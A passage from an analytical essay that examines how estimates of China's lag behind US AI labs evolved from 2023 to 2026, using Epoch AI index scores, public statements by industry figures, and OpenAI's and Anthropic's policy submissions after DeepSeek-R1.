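People also differed in how far they believed Chinese developers' scores. Clark warned that Chinese laboratories had sometimes been known to "juice their evals", meaning that their models looked good on paper but did badly in use, though he thought Tencent's paper measured and sensible. AINews, a digest for AI engineers, said in *Tencent's Hunyuan-Large claims to beat DeepSeek-V2 and Llama3-405B with LESS Data* (2024) that it applied "a high bar" to Chinese models, especially those from unknown teams. Such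 skeptics would have revised their estimates of the gap later than people who took the published scores at face value.

### What people in and around the two companies knew

Clark is the best source on Anthropic's view because he co-founded the company, headed its policy work, and wrote about new research as it appeared. In March 2021, soon after he left OpenAI, he reported in a newsletter headline that China had trained "a massive 10b model", almost certainly M6, which Alibaba and Tsinghua University had released a week before. Ding and Xiao quote his complaint that a Chinese paper on one such model did not discuss bias or ethics, which he considered typical of Chinese research organizations. In their own survey, however, 12 of the 26 projects had discussed such issues.

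Clark's tone was very different by November 2024, when he called Tencent's Hunyuan-Large world class by some measures. Singer later used this remark as evidence that Chinese companies were producing models at the frontier, but Clark's full comment was more cautious. He thought Tencent's model "might be competitive" with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models if its team had as much computing power as its Western counterparts, so he evidently didn't think it was competitive yet.

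Clark attributed the gap to computing power. "Competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters," he wrote. If Chinese researchers were as skilled as American ones, then the supply of chips was the main thing holding them back, and a government that wanted to preserve the American lead would have to protect its advantage in chips. Amodei and Pottinger made a similar case for chip controls in an op-ed eight weeks later, without naming a Chinese model. Chinese progress may therefore have strengthened Anthropic's argument, even though the op-ed shows no sign of this.

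This is the best evidence so far for the driver account in Anthropic's case, but it supports only a limited version. Amodei had already asked the government to secure the chip supply in July 2023, at a hearing where Stuart Russell described Chinese systems as copies. Hunyuan-Large gave Anthropic's leaders a better reason for a request they were already making. The newsletter also records Clark's views, which Amodei did not necessarily share.

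Most of the evidence about OpenAI's view comes from people around the company. Toner was on its board when she and her co-authors wrote that China was years behind, and she stayed until November 2023. Two months before that article, Smith, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, had said the gap was a matter of months. Altman had access to both opinions in the first half of 2023, and his remark to the Senate that year would have been consistent with either.

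Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, about seven weeks before Altman's July op-ed. According to Transformer, he expected China's leaders to grasp the importance of AGI and thought the free world might not survive if they got ahead. He wanted about a trillion dollars spent on computing and energy to prevent that. Much of this resembles Altman's op-ed, including the request for infrastructure. But Aschenbrenner was predicting what China would do once its leaders understood AGI, not reporting that Chinese models had improved. He also had money at stake, since he launched a hedge fund shortly afterward that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

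Altman gave little sign of following Chinese research closely. At Brookings that May, his interviewer asked about a Chinese method for releasing open models, which he had not seen. His unfamiliarity with one paper is weak evidence, since his staff would have read such research for him, but nothing he said at the webinar suggests that recent Chinese models had changed his view of the gap.

### Before or after the calls for a lead

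The estimates form a fairly clear sequence.

| Date | Source | Estimate of China's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao | Best models "not far behind" | Size and test scores of models from 2020 to 2022 |
| April 2023 | Brad Smith | Months behind | His ranking of leading organizations |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | Conversations with Chinese researchers, and weak products |
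| October 2023 | Eric Schmidt | "A couple years behind" | Shortages of chips and training data |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | "Possibly two years behind" | OpenAI's advance and chip restrictions |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years behind | His general judgment, with China short of chips |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Six to nine months behind for the best models | His judgment as a developer |
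| October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Five months behind, for 01.AI | Chatbot Arena ranking |
| November 2024 | Jack Clark | Perhaps ahead in open-weight models, but behind in computing power | Tencent's paper on Hunyuan-Large |
| November and December 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Very close behind, level or ahead | Qwen and Hunyuan, plus chips, power and subsidies |

Opinion had not shifted toward seeing the gap as narrow when Altman published his op-ed in July 2024. Tsai and Schmidt had both put it at about two years within the previous four months, and Altman wrote that the United States was ahead. The main exception is 01.AI. TMTPost's interviewer told Lee in October that the company's Yi-Large model had cut the gap to six months in May. Smith, of OpenAI's main investor Microsoft, had also called the gap narrow, but he had done so since 2023, so his view can't explain why Altman changed his message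 between May and July.

Schmidt's December remark suggests how the driver account could still be right. If China did most of its catching up in the second half of 2024, well-informed people at OpenAI might have noticed the beginning of it by July, before public estimates changed, since specialists often see a trend before commentators do. But Altman would then have acted on private information that he left out of the op-ed and that contradicted his statement about the American position, or at least made it misleading.

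Amodei published his October essay while estimates of the gap were falling. Lee had given his first low estimate the month before, and Clark and Schmidt published theirs the month after. Amodei could have known Clark's view before it was published, but Clark was reacting to a paper that Tencent released only in November. The entente strategy also depended on what autocracies might do with powerful AI, so Amodei could have proposed it whether the gap was six months or two years.

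The change in opinion came early enough to influence the last statements before R1. OpenAI published its Infrastructure Blueprint on November 13, two days after Clark's newsletter and five days before Schmidt's talk at Harvard. Like Schmidt, the Blueprint pointed to Chinese energy and chips. By January, when OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and the op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger came out, readers of the technology press would have heard repeatedly that China was close. OpenAI's language became sharper in those months. But Lehane said in January that the United States still had the lead, and Amodei and Pottinger said China would need years or decades to catch up in chips, so neither company was publicly using the new, lower estimates of the gap between models.

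## The gap as measured afterwards

In 2023 and 2024, estimates of China's lag relied on judgment, a single leaderboard or developers' own test scores. A more consistent measurement became possible in October 2025, when the research group Epoch AI began scoring models from both countries on one scale. Its scores go back to early 2023, so they give a rough idea of how far behind China was at the time of each statement. On the simplest reading, the lag was more than a year when Altman published his op-ed in July 2024 and about four months by that autumn. Both figures depend on how one treats small differences in score.

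### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because they can't separate weak models that all score close to zero or strong models that all score close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It started with nearly 40, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now uses 41.

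The method comes from educational testing. Two students who sat different exams can't be compared by their marks alone. But if enough other students sat both exams, their results show which exam was harder and by how much. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks in the same way, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses such links to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a number for its capability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores rise as models improve:

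expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. In its account of the method, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent as capability goes from 140 to 150. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the expected score rises only from 39 to 59 percent over the same range.

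A computer program estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the recorded results. It uses only test results, not release dates, developers or computing power. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. Because the units are arbitrary, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to those two.

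The formula also converts a difference in points into expected benchmark scores. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3 points and OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies halfway between them, R1 and o1 would be expected to score about 42 and 58 percent if the slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about 47 and 53 percent if it were as shallow as WeirdML's. The three-point difference is real, but a user might not notice it on many tasks.

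### From scores to months

Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. This description does not make entirely clear when the count stops. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 when it came out in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI gives the gap at that point as 14 months. But no scored Chinese model did better until September, when GPT-4 was 18 months old. The maximum of 14 months therefore seems to measure how long China took to catch up with a given model. Someone speaking in July 2024 would have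 been comparing V2 with a model that was already 16 months old.

The comparison below keeps the two figures apart. It follows these steps:

1. Take the highest-scoring Chinese model released by the date of the statement.
2. Among the American models that had the top US score when they came out, find the latest one that scores no more than one point above the Chinese model.
3. Count the months from that American model's release to the Chinese model's release, and then to the date of the statement.

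| Date of statement | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Latest US leader matched | Lag when the Chinese model came out | Lag on the date of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 125.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | GPT-4 (March 2023), 125.8 | 14 months | 16 months |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.3 | o1-mini, 136.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 130.0 | 3 months | 4 months |
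| November 13, 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.3 | o1-mini, 136.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 130.0 | 3 months | 5 months |
| January 6 and 13, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 136.5 | o1, 142.3 | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.4 | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| January 20, 2025 (R1's release) | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | o1, 142.3 | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.4 | 4 months | 4 months |

The table omits Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because its single score of 132.3 covers both a May 2024 version and a better one from that September. When Epoch AI later scored the two separately, the May version got 127.3. Because of choices like this, two of the lags fall slightly below the published minimum of four months.

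### The first statements, in 2023

When Altman and Amodei testified to the Senate in May and July 2023, the best American model was GPT-4, with a score of 125.8. The only Chinese model with a score by then was a small one from the start-up Baichuan, which Epoch AI leaves out of its calculation because it was probably not China's best. The first Qwen models with scores came out that September. They scored 104.8 and 111.8, which put the better one 14 points below GPT-4.

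It was also below GPT-3.5 Turbo (116.6), the model family that powered ChatGPT in November 2022. Yi-34B (117.3), released in November 2023, was the first scored Chinese model to pass it. On this evidence, Chinese developers took almost a year to match the original ChatGPT, and had not done so when Amodei asked the Senate to protect the American lead. But the scores come almost entirely from open-weight models and do not include Baidu's closed Ernie Bot.

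### July 2024

Altman's op-ed appeared when Chinese models' lag, measured in months, was near its widest. DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B (125.3) were about level with GPT-4, which by then had been on sale for 16 months. If those figures were exact, a close race could hardly have prompted him to write the op-ed.

These figures are far from exact. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on March 4, 2024, scores 126.57 and DeepSeek-V2 scores 125.54, so Opus misses the one-point limit for a match by three hundredths of a point. Had it counted, the lag on the day of the op-ed would have been about five months instead of 16. The scores can't reliably separate these models because Epoch AI's intervals overlap, running from 118.2 to 128.3 for V2, from 120.3 to 130.4 for Opus and from 118.6 to 130.4 for GPT-4. The safer conclusion is that the best Chinese models were about as good as GPT-4 and clearly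 behind the newest American ones, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests, where V2 trailed GPT-4o on everything.

The scores also partly support the driver account. Until V2 came out, Yi-34B was the highest-scoring Chinese model, ten points behind OpenAI's latest GPT-4 Turbo. V2 cut the gap to less than two points, and Epoch AI dates its release to May 7, the day of Altman's Brookings webinar. Someone at OpenAI who followed Chinese models could have seen a large jump that week. But the jump is partly an artifact, because several Chinese models from the preceding months, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, have no score.

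American developers then pulled ahead again. OpenAI released GPT-4o (128.5) the following week and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so the gap had grown to 4.5 points by July 25. China's lead in open-weight models had also ended with Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B (127.8) two days before the op-ed. If Altman was reacting to the gap between May and July, he became more insistent while it was widening.

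### Autumn 2024 and January 2025

By October 2024, when Amodei proposed the entente strategy and OpenAI published its national security statement, the lag had fallen to about four months. Qwen2.5-72B was close to both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four-month lag is slightly below Kai-Fu Lee's estimate at the time of five to nine months, and suggests that the people who cut their estimates that autumn were reacting to a real change.

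But the difference in points had grown since July, from 4.5 to about 7. A week before Qwen2.5 appeared, OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which raised the frontier by more than six points. A lag measured in months doesn't reflect such a jump until time passes without a Chinese model matching it. In October 2024, Chinese models would have seemed close behind when compared with GPT-4o but falling further behind when compared with o1-preview, which was the comparison OpenAI's staff had reason to make.

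DeepSeek-V3 seems to have closed much of that distance, but its score of 136.5 is misleading because it also covers the improved version that DeepSeek released in March 2025. That score puts V3 level with o1-mini, with a lag of four months when Amodei and Pottinger published their op-ed and OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint. When Epoch AI scored the versions separately in October 2025, the original V3 got 132.3 and the March version 136.2. In Epoch AI's 2026 revision, the original got 133.1. By the same rule, that matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 but not o1-mini, so the lag on January 6 becomes six and a half months, and V3 falls almost ten points behind o1.

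R1's position is more certain. It scored 139.3 against o1's 142.3 in the first set of figures, and 139.9 against 142.8 in the revision. By the one-point rule, R1 matched only o1-mini, which had come out four months earlier. But R1's interval (136.9 to 141.2) overlaps with o1's (140.0 to 143.9), and treating the two as equal puts the lag at about six weeks. If V3's original score is used, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nearly ten points to three in the 25 days between V3 and R1. No other change in this period was as large and as fast, except possibly the one V2 brought in May 2024.

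### What the scores leave out

Nobody could consult the index when Altman and Amodei made these statements. It also uses some benchmarks that did not exist yet, so it may reflect weaknesses in a 2024 model that no one had measured at the time. The two men had public leaderboards, the developers' papers and whatever tests their own staff ran. The index scores are therefore better evidence of the actual gap than of what either man believed about it.

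The index also covers only released models. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until April 2025. The released model scores 146.8, about ten points above V3 and seven above R1. It may have differed from the version announced in December, but OpenAI's executives had good reason in January 2025 to think their real lead was larger than the public one. A narrow public gap is therefore weaker evidence that they felt threatened.

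However, the table lacks scores for DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, 01.AI's Yi-Lightning and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, even though Eric Schmidt and Jack Clark both cited Tencent's work in November 2024. China may therefore have been closer that autumn than the table suggests.

A single number for capability also hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four separate skill scores, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so it is doubtful that benchmarks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty. It also cites evidence that scores vary along more than one dimension even among AI models alone. R1, for example, equaled o1 in mathematics but was far behind it in recalling facts.

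The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. For a comparison of open-weight and closed models in 2026, Epoch AI replaced the one-point rule with a statistical one. It repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated all the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months by this rule, and six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

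### Chinese models after R1

Chinese models kept improving for six months after R1. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, raising its score to 141.8, and on July 25 Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.0 in March, so the lag was still four months.

Chinese progress on the index then stalled. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September (145.3), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November (145.1) and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December (144.6) were no better than the July model. American models kept improving, with GPT-5 (150) in August and Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) in November. The gap grew from about 3.5 points in late July to almost 9, and the lag grew to about nine months. In December, Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which was released in April. The gap widened more clearly in the second half of 2025 than at any other time since R1. If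 Chinese progress drove the companies' rhetoric, the rhetoric should have eased in those months.

Chinese models regained some ground in 2026. In Epoch AI's revised scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in late January, nine months after o3's release. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 on April 20, between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro from October 2025 (150.2) and Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so it was five to six months behind.

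On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's reported results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old, so by these results the lag seems to have been a few weeks.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), is the most detailed attempt to check this. The 35 benchmarks included none on long documents, biology or cybersecurity, and almost no serious mathematics. Two thirds tested vision or agent tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs itself, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

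Kimi K3 had no official ECI score yet, so scaling01 calculated one from the first benchmark results and got 155.5, with an interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of American models from February and March 2026, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. An earlier estimate in the same article, converted from a different index, was 158.3, which would have put K3 level with GPT-5.5, then less than three months old. Both estimates rest on about a day of testing, and the lower one is more credible because it uses benchmark results directly.

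scaling01 also separates two questions that people often confuse. The lag usually quoted looks backward: how long ago was the United States where China is now? One can also ask how long China will need to reach the current American level. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which scaling01 estimated at about 161. On the trend for Chinese models, one would match it around March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forward-looking lag was therefore about twice the backward-looking one, though it depends on a forecast. Anthropic's employees had also been using Mythos Preview since February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

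### Why other measures disagree

Other organizations' measurements of the gap range from almost nothing to years. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, has evaluated DeepSeek's models since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates how far open-weight models trail the frontier. scaling01 applied the same method used on the ECI to an index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

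| Source | Date | Estimated gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, 2025 edition | January 2024 and February 2025 | 9.3 percent, then 1.7 percent | Leaderboard scores of the top US and Chinese models |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 edition | March 2026 | Under 3 percent | The same |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Seven months on average | Chinese and US models on many benchmarks |
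| CAISI | May 2026 | About eight months | DeepSeek V4 and US models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Four to seven months | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| scaling01, using the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and US models |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Kimi K3 and US models |

Stanford's figures look smallest partly because they are percentages of leaderboard scores. Like chess ratings, these scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but the percentage is not. With scores of around 1,300, a 1.7 percent gap is about 22 points, so users would prefer the American model's answer in about 53 percent of direct comparisons. With a 9.3 percent gap, they would prefer it in about two thirds, so the narrowing during 2024 was large. But users mostly ask questions that many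 models answer well, so votes can be nearly even when one model is much better at hard problems.

The choice of tasks explains much of the rest. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis' index by weight. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, in which Chinese models do well. CAISI found larger differences in harder technical work. In September 2025 it reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.

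Developers can also prepare for tests they know. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public tests may overstate their abilities. CAISI has an advantage here because it runs its own evaluations, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, so it is not a disinterested judge of Chinese models. Its estimate of eight months is more convincing because the British institute's and the ECI's figures are fairly close to it.

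The gap is much larger when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. The highest estimate for a leading Chinese model of 2025 is 1.5 × 10²⁵, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from September, although Epoch AI marks this figure as speculative. If that figure is right, Alibaba was still using less computing power than OpenAI had used two and a half years earlier, and the American company xAI had already trained Grok 3 with more than 20 times as much as Alibaba used.

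The two-and-a-half-year lag in training computation doesn't mean that Chinese models were that far behind in capability, because better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less computation. A developer that distills a stronger model can save even more. American companies benefit from better methods too. GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, with less than a fifth of the estimated training computation.

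Computing power still matters after training because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run, and how fast. scaling01 gives this as one reason benchmark lags understate the American advantage. It also helps explain how Amodei and Pottinger could reasonably write in January 2025 that China was years behind in chips, even though the best Chinese model trailed by four to seven months.

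## What the labs said after DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, and Anthropic called for a democratic lead much more often than before. The argument for a lead changed less. Anthropic used R1 to support chip controls it already wanted, while OpenAI lowered its estimate of the American lead but kept most of its program. Both companies added requests over the following year, only some of which concerned Chinese models.

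### A Chinese company on an expected curve

Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek on January 29, 2025, two days after the market fall. He later told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that he wrote it because people who had not followed the field were misreading DeepSeek's low costs. Amodei argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected:

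1. The cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should now cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost up to eight times less than Sonnet.

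DeepSeek's figure was $5.6 million. Eight times that is about $45 million, and Amodei put Sonnet's cost at a few tens of millions. He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on the trend. Outsiders can't check this closely, because he gave no exact cost for Sonnet and relied on his own estimate of how much worse V3 was. He also had a commercial reason to play down a cheap competitor.

Amodei said the size of Chinese progress had not surprised him. But he noted that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese, which had "never happened before" and was "geopolitically significant".

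### Why R1 strengthened an existing case

Amodei argued that export controls still mattered, though some people took DeepSeek's success as proof that they had failed. He said companies spend whatever they save through efficiency on training better models, so they would keep needing more chips. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI in what he called a "bipolar" world, and China might take a commanding lead by directing more talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they could use it to build better AI and perhaps make their lead last.

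DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide purchases on that scale but not purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion, so he believed export controls could still stop China from getting millions of chips.

Jeffrey Ding disputed the military part of this argument in ChinAI. He pointed out that Chinese businesses had adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and that the US military probably led the world in using private technology firms for it. If Ding is right, equally good models would not give China the advantage Amodei feared. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes another objection, that China might steal the first such models. It also includes a partial reply, that China might still lack the chips to run enough copies.

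Amodei and Pottinger had already made most of the essay's case in their op-ed three weeks earlier, saying that powerful AI was about two years away and that chips would decide who led. The main new request was to ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2024 for the Chinese market. The H20 is poor at initial training but good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in huge quantities. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a competitive reasoning model. Of all Anthropic's requests, the H20 ban is the one that R1 most plausibly prompted.

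Amodei addressed the timing in the ChinaTalk interview, published on February 5. He said he had felt "for a long time" that keeping the United States ahead of China was very important. "This is not anything new," he said, adding that he was just talking about it for the first time. His claim to have long held this view supports the reinforcement account, though people tend to remember their views as more constant than they were. Taken literally, his claim to be talking about it for the first time is wrong, since he had made the case in the op-ed a month earlier. He may have meant that he had never discussed the conflict between racing China and being careful, which Schneider had asked about.

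He also said Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer "for over a year", and that this had informed its expectations. This allows the driver account to start earlier, because it means Anthropic was watching DeepSeek well before Amodei proposed the entente strategy in October 2024. But DeepSeek's best model in early 2024 competed with GPT-3.5, so Anthropic could have been impressed only by DeepSeek's promise then.

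In the same interview, Amodei returned to his 2023 argument that a lead gives time for safety work, which he and Pottinger had left out. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down without such a lead.

Anthropic responded to the Paris AI summit that same month by listing three subjects that it said needed more attention. The first was the need for democracies to lead in AI and keep authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance. Anthropic mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek, although R1 had been in the news for weeks. It based the urgency on a forecast that AI would match "a country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic may have omitted China and DeepSeek out of tact, since China took part in the summit,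 but it evidently thought it could make its argument without R1.

### The March 2025 submissions

In early 2025 the White House asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on March 6 and OpenAI on March 13. The two companies used R1 quite differently in their replies, though The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* treated them as a shared warning. The table compares each company's last statement before R1 with its submission.

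| | January 2025, before R1 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Chip controls can protect the US lead as powerful AI arrives, likely by 2027 | The same, with powerful AI possible from late 2026 |
| Anthropic's requests | Restrict overseas data centers that might help China, and track hardware exports | Also control the H20, require anti-smuggling agreements, fund enforcement, and test foreign models |
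| Anthropic's evidence about China | Inferior chips, and ways around the controls | Smuggling risks, and R1's answers about biological weapons |
| OpenAI's claim | The US leads, but the lead is "not guaranteed" | The lead "is not wide and is narrowing" |
| OpenAI's requests | AI infrastructure, exemption from state rules, freedom to learn from public information | Much the same, plus revised export rules and an explicit defense of training on copyrighted work |
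| OpenAI's evidence about China | Investment that might go to Chinese-backed projects | The same, plus R1 |

Anthropic (2025) discussed R1 in its section on government testing. Its evaluations had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. But Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek did not yet have capabilities that directly affected national security. It concluded that the US government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic. If such tests found critical risks, it thought developers should have to test their systems. This partly restored the request for compulsory testing that had been left out of the op-ed.

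The section on chips doesn't mention R1. It credits export controls with keeping rivals from "significant advances in AI development capabilities", an odd claim to make six weeks after R1, which Amodei had called a milestone. It asks that countries at high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It also asks officials to reconsider a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Both proposals extend the January request about overseas data centers.

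OpenAI relied on R1 much more heavily. Lehane (2025), who signed the submission, wrote that R1 was noteworthy as a gauge of the competition, "not because of its capabilities", which were at best equal to those of several American models. He wrote that it showed the American lead was narrowing. In January he had said only that the lead was not guaranteed, so here a Chinese model did change OpenAI's public estimate of the US position.

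R1 changed OpenAI's proposals much less. Lehane wrote that the copyright proposal updated January's Economic Blueprint and the others came from it. In the copyright section, he added R1 to an existing argument. Altman had written in July 2024 that American leadership was "far from guaranteed", without citing a Chinese model. Lehane repeated the phrase in March 2025 and cited DeepSeek's rapid advances as the reason. He warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies could not.

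R1 is weak evidence for that warning. By DeepSeek's account, R1 learned to reason by training on problems with checkable answers, and V3's low cost came from engineering. Neither suggests that DeepSeek owed its success to books or articles that American companies couldn't use. Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", but the submission gives no evidence of subsidies, and a hedge fund backs the company. Amodei had written in January that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, only as people "beholden to an authoritarian government".

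The companies also wanted different changes to the AI Diffusion Framework, the export rule from January. Anthropic wanted it to cover smaller chip orders. OpenAI wanted to add more countries to the most trusted group and remove limits on how much computing power those countries could buy. Like Anthropic, OpenAI suggested that controls might cover chips for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning. Otherwise, each company treated R1 as a reason for the export policy that fit its existing view of the competition.

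### OpenAI's later moves

Altman had asked senators in 2023 to consider licensing powerful models and making developers test them. By March 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government, and protection from state laws for companies that joined. In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. He thought American models were the best in the world, but not by a large margin.

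R1 may have made that position easier to defend, but didn't create it. OpenAI had asked for an exemption from state rules a week before R1 appeared, in a document that named no Chinese model. By May, it was also addressing an administration and a Senate majority that were much less interested in regulating AI than senators had been in 2023.

The same month OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help other governments build data centers and bring ChatGPT to their citizens. OpenAI presented this as a way to spread democratic AI and give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions. The March submission had already set out the commercial reasoning in sales terms, defining the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the market America could serve as every country that preferred to build on "democratic rails". Altman's 2024 op-ed had included a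 milder version of this idea, which he called commercial diplomacy.

OpenAI's release of two open-weight models in August 2025 is better evidence that Chinese progress drove the company's actions. Altman told CNBC that month that competition from Chinese open models was a major factor in the decision, because without an American alternative much of the world would build on Chinese ones. OpenAI's policy papers rarely cited Chinese progress so directly as a reason for something the company had done. But this was a decision about products, made a year after Altman first called for a democratic lead.

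### From 18 months to six

Anthropic tested R1, and Jack Clark presented the results to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that the United States had to take "decisive action to ensure America prevails" and that winning would not be enough unless developers got safety right.

In his evidence, Clark stressed how far behind DeepSeek was. On some of the tests Anthropic used for dangerous capabilities, both the original R1 and the May 2025 update were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. In one test, a model had to rewrite code so that another AI model would train faster. The original R1 achieved a median speedup of 0.4 percent and the update 8.5 percent, compared with 26 percent for a Claude model from October 2024 and 200 percent for Claude Opus 4. On a set of tasks about designing and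 acquiring dangerous pathogens, the update scored about 22 points out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Clark thought Anthropic's private tests showed that the update wasn't close to the frontier, although public tests had suggested it was.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these comparisons, since it chose the tests and its own models scored higher on most of them. But Clark reported that the R1 models beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

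In September, Clark answered the committee's follow-up questions in writing. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) gives Anthropic's assessment that R1 "temporarily narrowed the lead" from 18 months to six. This is the most important evidence that Chinese progress drove Anthropic's calls for a democratic lead, since a company that believed its country's lead had shrunk by two thirds would have good reason to make those calls more forcefully.

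Clark didn't explain how Anthropic had arrived at 18 months, and he hadn't mentioned the figure in June. It also conflicts with Amodei's essay, which put V3 close to American models only seven to 10 months older. If V3 had already reached that point in December, R1 alone can't have cut the lead from 18 months. Eighteen months is closer to the 16 months that Epoch AI's scores give for July 2024, so Clark may have been comparing R1 with DeepSeek's earlier models. He was also writing eight months after the event, in answers in which he urged Congress to tighten controls.

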